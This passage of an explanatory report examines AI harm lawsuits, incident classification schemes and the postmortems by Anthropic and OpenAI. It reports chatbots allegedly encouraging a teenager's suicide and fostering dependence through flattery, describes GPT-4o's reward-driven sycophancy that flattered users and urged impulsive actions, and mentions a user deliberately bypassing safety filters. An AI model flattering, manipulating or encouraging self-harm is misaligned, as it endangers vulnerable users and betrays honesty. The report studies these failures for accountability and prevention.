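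A court is now unlikely to decide the facts. KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family. The company also faced lawsuits from other families when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed the app as harmless despite "knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). If the states could prove that, the company's conduct would be closer to recklessness than to negligence.

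### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of rushing it to market for profit. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they claim, among other things, that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This legal test is based on the user's reasonable expectations and does not depend on what OpenAI intended.

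OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Raine had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accused Raine of breaking its terms of use and deliberately bypassing its safety filters. The family's lawyer says the company released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) said the complaint quoted Raine's chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

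The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts compares what happened to Raine with what would have happened without ChatGPT. If he would have died at the same time anyway, then by this simple comparison ChatGPT did not make him worse off. But existing risk factors do not establish that he would have. A person already at risk may be more easily harmed by a bad response, and may also be more likely to survive if someone helps in time. As with the women in the mammography trial, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, though here a court can at least read the conversations. Evidence that chatbots comfort many other users would not settle whether ChatGPT made Raine worse off either.

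The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI had built in a precaution that often worked as designed. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, so the family can ask why the conversations continued.

OpenAI's point about its terms of use raises the question of whether it could have foreseen the misuse. A company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can expect some of them to break its rules, and some people in distress to disguise what they mean. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if getting around the filters had taken unusual skill. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 say that some of its safeguards are easy to circumvent, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

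Those eight states also accuse OpenAI of releasing successive models without enough safety testing, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The first accusation describes the kind of haste that Zwetsloot and Dafoe would attribute partly to competition. The second alleges a deliberate choice, though a company could intend to make users dependent without intending to injure them. These too are allegations that no court has yet tested.

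A California court is handling *Raine* together with similar cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it coordinated 12 of them in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules for defective products. Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the families' negligence claims would still depend on what the company should have foreseen and done.

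The answer may differ from case to case, because OpenAI knew more as time passed. When Raine died, Garcia's lawsuit had already been public for several months, but it concerned another company's app. In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued OpenAI over ChatGPT itself. His family alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI can still dispute that ChatGPT caused his death, but it can hardly argue that nobody had warned it of the danger. Its defence against a negligence claim would have to rest largely on the precautions it added after the Raines' lawsuit and on whether stronger ones were practical.

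## How incidents are classified and what the records show

A lawsuit can warn other companies only if they can find it and tell how closely it resembles their own situation. Researchers and public bodies therefore collect AI incidents and sort them into categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes schemes that classify incidents by cause from schemes that classify them by harm. An engineer trying to avoid repeating a design mistake would search by cause, and an insurer would probably search by harm.

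### Schemes for causes

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor) proposes the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy for inferring the technical causes of incidents from public reports. Annotators label the system's goal, the methods used to build it and the technical failure. They mark each label "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it.

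In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". News reports made it obvious that the system's goal was translation, and they mentioned that Facebook used neural networks and that Arabic has many dialects. To infer the cause, coders compare a case like this with earlier translation incidents and draw on what specialists know about translation software. The labels in this case included "limited training data".

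Coders can use this method even when a company has published almost nothing about its system. But they can then use a wrong guess about one translation system as evidence about the next. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor's coders labelled, 49 per cent of the labels were "known". The incidents had almost four technical causes each on average, so a chart that gave each incident one cause would leave out most of them. On the AI Incident Database's GMF page, the most common known cause is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. The term usually means that a system did badly on cases unlike its training data.

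The causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is much coarser. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, coders record whether the main cause was an AI, a human or something else, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Of the 988 incidents with these labels, coders attributed 699 mainly to AI and 281 mainly to a human. An incident labelled "AI" is not necessarily a technical failure, because a system can produce harmful content while working as specified.

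The taxonomy defines an intentional outcome as an expected result of pursuing a goal. That definition does not clearly separate a purpose from a known side effect, so two coders could disagree about whether to classify debts that the benefits office's managers foresaw but did not want as intentional.

### Schemes for harms

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, describe the harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under this framework, an AI harm has four elements:

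- an entity, such as a person, a company or the natural environment;
- a harm that the entity suffered or could plausibly have suffered;
- an AI system;
- a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

The link between an AI system and a harm is direct only if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase include the Tempe crash but exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the train's brakes after a maintenance check. They also allow for systems that harm people while functioning as expected.

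CSET's coders separate tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones, such as discrimination. They also record how close a tangible harm came to happening. For example, a self-driving car might run a red light because low sun has hidden the signal from its camera. The coders would record this same failure as a harm event if the car hit a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumped clear at the last second, and only a potential for harm if the junction was empty.

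People disagree more often about intangible harms. At a Scottish football match in 2020, an automated camera repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to broadcast the action. Hoffmann and Frase point out that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

The MIT domain taxonomy has seven broad domains, including discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and privacy and security. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as a scheme for harms, but some of its domains describe causes, such as "AI system safety, failures and limitations" and "malicious actors and misuse". A death caused by a robot could come under either of these, depending on whether the robot was faulty or someone had deliberately misused it. A chart of the domains therefore cannot show how many people died.

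### The Air Canada chatbot under four schemes

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

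In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so two careful coders could reasonably classify the incident as follows.

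| Scheme | One coder | Another coder |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: chatbot (known). Method: transformer, the design behind most language models (potential). Failure: misinformation generation hazard (potential). | Goal: chatbot (known). Method: conditional logic (potential). No technical cause, because an employee wrote the wrong answer. |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; after deployment | Human; unintentional; before deployment |
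| CSET harm framework | Tangible harm event: financial loss | Not an AI harm, because the chatbot followed fixed rules |
| MIT domain taxonomy | False or misleading information | Lack of capability or robustness |

Most of these disagreements arise because it is not known whether Air Canada's chatbot chose from answers that employees had written in advance. Many company chatbots still worked this way when Moffatt had his conversation, which was before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Air Canada's did too, the software may have worked correctly and delivered a sentence that was already wrong when someone wrote it. CSET's own version of its framework for the AI Incident Database excludes rule-based software, so in that case Moffatt's loss would not count as an AI harm under that version.

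Knowing how the chatbot worked would not settle the disagreement under the MIT domain taxonomy. If a language model invented the rule, the incident involved both false information and a lack of reliability. A third coder might choose "overreliance and unsafe use", because Moffatt trusted the answer without reading the linked page. The definition does not rule out that label, though it seems unfair to a customer who was using the airline's own website.

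None of the four schemes has a field for the standard the chatbot failed to meet. Moffatt could reasonably expect the airline's website to state its rules correctly. The airline presumably intended this too, but its written specification is not public. A researcher who saw only the labels would know that a customer lost money because of false information, but not whether the chatbot had departed from its specification.

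### How far coders agree

Researchers often measure agreement between coders with a score of the form

agreement = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement they observe and *D*ₑ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1, and coders who agree no more than chance would predict score 0. For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the usual version counts large disagreements more heavily.

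Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement score for the severity of the harm was only 0.31, meaning they disagreed 69 per cent as much as they would have by chance. Their score for each system's risk level under the European Union's AI Act was 0.56. Ten incidents are too few for precise estimates, but the reviewers had the same reports and instructions, so the low score for severity is a reason for caution about those ratings.

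MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify incidents because people cannot keep up with the number of reports. On the AI Act risk levels, four of the eight models in the study initially agreed with the reviewers' final labels less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the final labels at least as well as the two people agreed with each other on all five classifications. However, the researchers had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents they used for this test, so the model may do worse on new ones. The two people also had low agreement on severity, so matching them there is weak evidence that the model classifies severity well.

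### What studies of incidents have found

Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023) analysed 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023 in *How Does AI Fail Us?*, an early attempt to sort failures of all kinds. They identified six modes of failure: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. Only artifact malfunction clearly corresponds to technical failure. For example, the health-care algorithm that predicted costs was biased but still met its specification.

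The spread of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, has since changed the kinds of incident that people report. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Two of the researchers coded the incidents by hand, starting from Raji and colleagues' taxonomy of failures. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two affected groups, and as many failures as applied.

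About 60 per cent of the incidents involved a failure in how people used the system. The most common such failure was malicious use, which accounted for 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Most incidents harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the system, such as a woman whose face appeared in fake pornography. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which users were usually the ones harmed. When generative AI harmed its users, the most common failure was hallucination.

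About 24 per cent of the incidents involved a failure in development or evaluation, a group that includes hallucinations and faulty safeguards. An incident could belong to several groups. When lawyers filed invented citations, for example, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination and improper use, because the lawyers should have checked the citations.

Some of the harms in the data may never have happened, because the coders assumed the worst plausible outcome when a report did not state whether anyone was harmed. In one case, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The coders treated the decision as a mistake, though the report did not establish that it was.

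In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or may have harmed someone under 18. They classified each incident by its primary failure, the one most directly involved in the harm.

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment failure | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
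| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy or data handling | 59 | 4% |

The largest category, with 398 incidents, was violation of contextual norms, meaning that a system's behavior did not suit the setting. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models alone cannot anticipate the harms that people most often report for children. That conclusion seems sound, but the exact shares are less reliable. Two coders scored 0.67 for agreement on failures in a sample of 150 incidents before resolving their differences, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional.

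An incident's category can depend on which single failure the coder chooses. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a technical failure, although they attribute the severity of the harm to the lack of a human check before the police responded. A coder who considered the missing check more important could have put the case in the organisational category without disputing any of the facts.

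### Shares attributed to technical failure

The studies do not agree on the share of incidents that involve technical failure, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Incidents | Category closest to technical failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499 | Failures in development or evaluation | 24% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | Model behaviour or technical failure | 15% |
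| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | 988 | Lack of capability or robustness | 26% |

Jiao and colleagues' figure is probably lower partly because they allowed only one failure per incident. If they had counted every contributing failure, as Li and colleagues did, the technical share would have been the same or higher. The sources also differ. About 86 per cent of the incidents involving children came from an OECD monitor that Li and colleagues avoided because it collects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly.

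The shares also depend on whether we count intended harm. If we remove the 198 incidents of malicious use from Li and colleagues' data, failures in development or evaluation make up as much as 39 per cent of the remaining 301. Doing the same with Jiao and colleagues' data raises their figure from 15 to 18 per cent. The headline figures include intended harm, so they don't measure how often technical failure contributes to unintended harm.

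None of these categories matches technical failure exactly. A chatbot that gives a false answer may still be within the error rate its specification allows, but a coder would normally record the answer as a hallucination. Coders seldom see the specification, so they judge the system by what a reasonable user would expect.

### Why the counts are not rates

By the end of July 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618, according to Atherton. The OECD monitor listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards around the end of September. The OECD figure is about 11 times as high mainly because its monitor gathers events automatically from news articles, whereas editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database.

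Database editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. If Air Canada's chatbot had given 50 passengers the same wrong answer, an editor could record one incident or 50. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Several news reports may also describe the same event. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports in March 2026 but only 1,366 distinct incidents.

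Even a perfectly consistent count would not measure how dangerous AI is. Roughly,

recorded incidents = *U* × *h* × *r*,

where *U* is how many times people use AI systems, *h* is the chance that a use leads to harm, and *r* is the share of harmful events that reach the database. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. If use had doubled each year while the risk of each use fell by a quarter, the count would have risen by the same amount, since 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The count could also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI. Without knowing *U* and *r*, we cannot tell whether AI became safer or more dangerous.

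The value of *r* varies greatly between countries and kinds of harm. Hoffmann and Frase found in 2023 that more than 99 per cent of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English. In 2026, the editors searched Balkan news sources for incidents they had previously missed. Atherton then searched older local coverage to follow up reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election. More than a dozen of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo. Other small countries may have had as many incidents that nobody looked for.

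Journalists are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than an incorrect letter about housing benefit. Companies have little reason to publish problems they discover internally, and employees may hide their use of AI. Harms that build up slowly, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, often have no single event to report. As a result, some harms from systems that work as specified may be especially hard to find in the records.

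Changes in the mix of incidents can also mislead, because the share of failures can fall while their number rises. If a database has 50 failures among 100 incidents in one year and 80 among 250 in a later year, the share falls from 50 to 32 per cent, although the number has grown by more than half. According to MIT, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 57 per cent of incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35 per cent over the whole period. These percentages alone do not show whether the number of failures fell.

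Harmless failures are the largest gap in the records. The databases accept some near misses, but a failure that someone corrects before it does harm seldom makes the news. We therefore cannot use the records to work out how often technical failures lead to harm. Suppose a database contains 20 harmful failures of one product from one year. The database would look the same whether the product failed 1,000 times that year, with 2 per cent of failures causing harm, or 100,000 times, with 0.02 per cent causing harm.

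Companies often have the missing information. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people reported 38.3 per cent of the problems and automated monitors detected the rest. A company with such records can also count how often customers use its service, so it can calculate incident rates that outsiders cannot.

Public databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to show that a chatbot can misstate a refund rule and cost a customer money, and an airline planning a chatbot can learn from it without knowing how common such mistakes are.

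### A minimum record

A short record is useful if it keeps the facts that classification schemes tend to merge or leave out. It should state which standard the system breached, what caused the event, what harm followed, whether anyone intended the harm, and at what stage the problem arose. Each entry also needs a level of confidence. Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template lets people mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels work here. The Air Canada case could look like this:

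| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard breached | A customer could reasonably expect the airline's website to state its refund rule correctly. | Known |
| | Whether the chatbot departed from its written specification | Unknown |
| Cause | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy page. | Known |
| | Whether a model invented the answer or an employee wrote it | Unknown |
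| Harm | One passenger lost C$650.88 until a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. | Known |
| | How many other passengers received the same answer | Unknown |
| Intention | Nobody intended to mislead the passenger. | Estimated |
| Stage | The harm occurred while the chatbot was in public use. | Known |
| | Whether the mistake was already there at launch | Unknown |

The record can leave entries unknown when a case is uncertain, so coders don't have to pick a single category. Two coders who disagreed about the Air Canada labels could probably both accept it, and anyone who later learned how the chatbot worked could complete the unknown entries. An investigator can also use those entries to decide what to request from the airline, starting with the chatbot's logs and the source of its answer.

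Sidhu and colleagues recommend describing what a system did separately from why it did it, and letting people update a report as they learn more. This helps because the first explanation is often wrong. After the faulty wage update, for example, the benefits office could write "300 claims flagged; recorded incomes about four times too high; cause unknown" and add the cause later.

The office should fill in the same record when a failure harms nobody, with "none" under harm. If it also logs how many claims the system scores, it can calculate how often the system fails and what share of those failures affects a claimant. Ten no-harm records from a quiet month might show that officers caught every mistake only because they had time to read each file.

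## How developers should respond to each kind of failure

When the benefits office discovers that its system has flagged 300 sound claims, it has to act before it knows why. Payments may stop the next morning, but finding the fault could take a week. The office would usually begin its response in this order, though some of the steps overlap:

1. Limit the damage. The office releases the payments and goes back to the previous version of the wage software.
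2. Preserve the logs and settings. An engineer copies the stored incomes, the scores, the threshold and the version numbers before anyone overwrites them.
3. Reproduce the behaviour. The engineer runs one of the claims through a copy of the faulty version and changes one thing at a time until the wrong flag disappears.
4. Decide which standard the system breached: its written specification, its developers' intention or what claimants could reasonably expect.
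5. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.
6. Tell the people affected what happened and what they can do about it.
7. Watch for the failure to return.

The first two steps can conflict, because restoring an old version may erase the evidence. Copying the records first might take a few minutes, which is usually worth the delay unless someone is in immediate danger. Developers should not wait for a full explanation before telling the people affected. A claimant whose payment has already stopped needs to warn her landlord, even if nobody can yet say what went wrong. Legal deadlines may also require a report before the investigation ends.

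Stopping a failure is often a separate job from repairing its cause. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the serious incidents, mistakes in code caused 21.5 per cent, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent by changing code. They ended 15.2 per cent by returning to an earlier version or setting, and 19.7 per cent stopped when the service recovered by itself. Quick measures make sense while customers are waiting, but they may leave the mistake in place. If the benefits office restores its old software and never finds the fault, a programmer may copy the fault into next month's update.

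### Matching the remedy to the cause

To choose a lasting remedy, developers can first ask whether people would still have been harmed if the system had followed its specification perfectly. If so, someone has to change the specification or the objective. If not, developers should find out whether the same system, or a similar one, normally handles such cases correctly. If it does, there is probably a defect to repair. If even good systems sometimes get these cases wrong, the failure is a limitation, and developers have to design around it. If no available data could support the task, the only remedy is to stop attempting it.

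| Cause | Remedy | Example | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Repair it. | A software update treats monthly wages as weekly. | Retraining the model, which would still receive false incomes |
| Limitation | Restrict the use or add safeguards. | A chatbot sometimes invents appeal deadlines. | Correcting each wrong answer after a claimant reports it |
| Wrong objective | Rewrite the objective. | A health-care algorithm predicts cost when hospitals need to know who is ill. | Predicting cost more accurately |
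| Impossible task | Withdraw the system. | Software infers criminality from faces. | Adding a human reviewer, who could not check the scores either |

The same wrong output can need different remedies depending on its cause. If an employee wrote the false refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave to Jake Moffatt, the airline could solve the problem by correcting a sentence. If a language model generated the rule, the chatbot could still produce other false rules after that correction, so the airline would need a safeguard, such as showing customers the official policy instead of a generated summary.

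Restrictions need a review date, because a newer model may no longer have the limitation that prompted them. Removing an agent's permission to take an action is more reliable than telling it not to.

Rewriting an objective is a job for managers, and perhaps legislators, as well as programmers. A hazard analysis such as STPA can help them find what the old objective left out.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

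In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

The first began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for much longer inputs, and its routing software mistakenly sent them some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the software tended to send a person's later messages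 to the same server as the first.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some of its servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The last bug was harder to find. When Claude writes, software chooses each next piece of text from among the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the bug. In late August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

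Anthropic normally tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still earn full marks. The low initial rate did not help. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, a tester who sends 100 independent requests has a

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

chance of never reaching one. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the bugs harder to reproduce.

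Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms on 16 September. It reversed the other two changes, though it never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there only as a precaution. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most likely text, accepting a small loss of efficiency. For the longer term, it developed tests that better distinguish a working installation of a model from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

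These were defects by Anthropic's own standard that users should get answers of the same quality whichever hardware handles their request. The company also informed users in stages on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). It first announced an investigation, then added another affected model, and later reported that it knew the causes and promised the technical account.

### A flattering update at OpenAI

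On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed, among other things, how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

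A simplified example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*, flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The flattering answer gets a higher reward than the honest one once *w*, the weight on approval, is above one third. If the weight starts at 0.2, either of two changes that each add 0.1 still leaves the honest answer with the higher reward. Making both changes raises the weight to 0.4, and training then favours the flattering answer.

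OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but mostly described this as a change in tone. None of the tests required before release measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease.

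By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then decided that problems such as flattery, deception and unreliability could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It began adding tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also said it was revising how it used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the effects to be subtle.

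The update was a technical failure when judged against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery. But the training program worked correctly. It reinforced answers that earned high rewards, and some of those answers were flattering. The main remedy therefore had to be changing what OpenAI rewarded and what it checked.

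OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying customers said they preferred its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not give flattery as a reason.

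### How the two responses differed

| | Anthropic, August to September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Three bugs in the software and servers running the models | Training that gave too much weight to agreeable answers |
| Detection | Complaints that at first resembled normal variation in feedback | User feedback and internal signals soon after release |
| Why tests missed it | The tests were too noisy to detect damaged answers. | No release test measured flattery, and trial users liked the model. |
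| Immediate remedy | Correct the routing and reverse two changes | Change the instructions, then restore the old version |
| Lasting remedy | Tests that detect broken installations, run continuously | New tests, different use of feedback and power to block a release |
| Duration | About six weeks on Anthropic's own platforms | About five days |

OpenAI was faster partly because it had one release to suspect, and everyone using the new version could encounter the behaviour. At Anthropic, three bugs affected different models at different times, and many users noticed nothing.

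Neither company's new tests would have helped the other much. The flattering GPT-4o would have passed a test for broken installations, because the servers were running the model exactly as OpenAI had trained it. A test for flattery would not have caught stray Thai characters.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reversed recent changes. Anthropic removed a faulty setting, which eliminated that fault. OpenAI's return to an old version was only a temporary fix, because training another model on the same mixture of rewards could have produced the same behaviour again.

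The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. Anthropic, for instance, had an interest in denying rumours that it reduced quality when its servers were busy. Still, both companies admitted specific mistakes that users could not have discovered, so their accounts are more useful than a general apology.

### When the complaints returned

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes, which needed different remedies.

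On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits could make the program appear frozen. The new setting worked as intended, but users said they would rather have better answers, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A second change had a bug that cleared old reasoning at every turn instead of just once after an hour without activity, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

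The clearing bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated internal changes also made it hard for staff to reproduce. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic's promises of September 2025 concerned the servers that run the models, whereas the new problems arose in the product built on top of them, so it would be unfair to say the promises had failed. But the company's tests and internal use again did not reproduce the problems at first. It has since promised to release risky changes more gradually and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits, modest compensation that it had not mentioned in its account of the 2025 bugs.

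### What automated monitors miss

In all these cases, users helped to reveal a problem that the company's tests had missed. This seems to be common. According to Chen and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of generative AI incidents at Microsoft, compared with 13.7 per cent of incidents in the company's other cloud services.

One reason is that monitoring software can record a wrong answer as a success. A typical monitor in the study raised an alarm if more than 4 per cent of a service's calls failed within an hour. A call in which a chatbot promptly returns a false appeal deadline would not count as a failure. Among the serious incidents, 14.5 per cent involved invalid output, such as poor answers or content filters that blocked the wrong things. The others mainly involved slow or unavailable services and failed deployments, which ordinary monitors are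 better at detecting.

Nearly half of the services were also still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software. False alarms made up 11.0 per cent of the incidents that monitors reported for generative AI, compared with 3.8 per cent elsewhere. Engineers cannot simply make the monitors more sensitive, because they would then spend more time on false alarms. Generative AI incidents also took, on average, about 70 per cent longer to bring under control.

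These figures come from one company and end in February 2024, so monitoring may well have improved. The incidents also include any service disruption, whether or not it harmed anyone. But better monitors will not detect everything. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to see harms spread across many people or organisations, and depend on those affected to report them. They add that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

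A complaints channel is therefore part of how a developer detects failures. At Microsoft, about 14 per cent of the generative AI incidents reported by people had to move from one team to another, compared with about 9 per cent of those reported by monitors. This is partly because a monitor's report identifies the service at fault. The benefits office could narrow the gap by automatically attaching the claim number and software version to each complaint, since claimants can't be expected to know either.

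### Investigating an agent

Investigators need more records when an agent fails, because the cause may lie in a web page, a tool or an earlier step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. It divides possible causes into three groups and lists the records that investigators need to test each one.

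| Group | What it covers | Especially useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its users and tools) | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, technical documentation and a log of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the available tools and the information the agent received | User requests, web pages and other outside text, and the tools' versions, permissions, errors and state |
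| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code that does part of the job, which is an error of observation. It might fail to understand that a subscription requires repeated charges. It might decide to build its own form for card numbers when a safer one is available, or carry out a good plan badly by leaving out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

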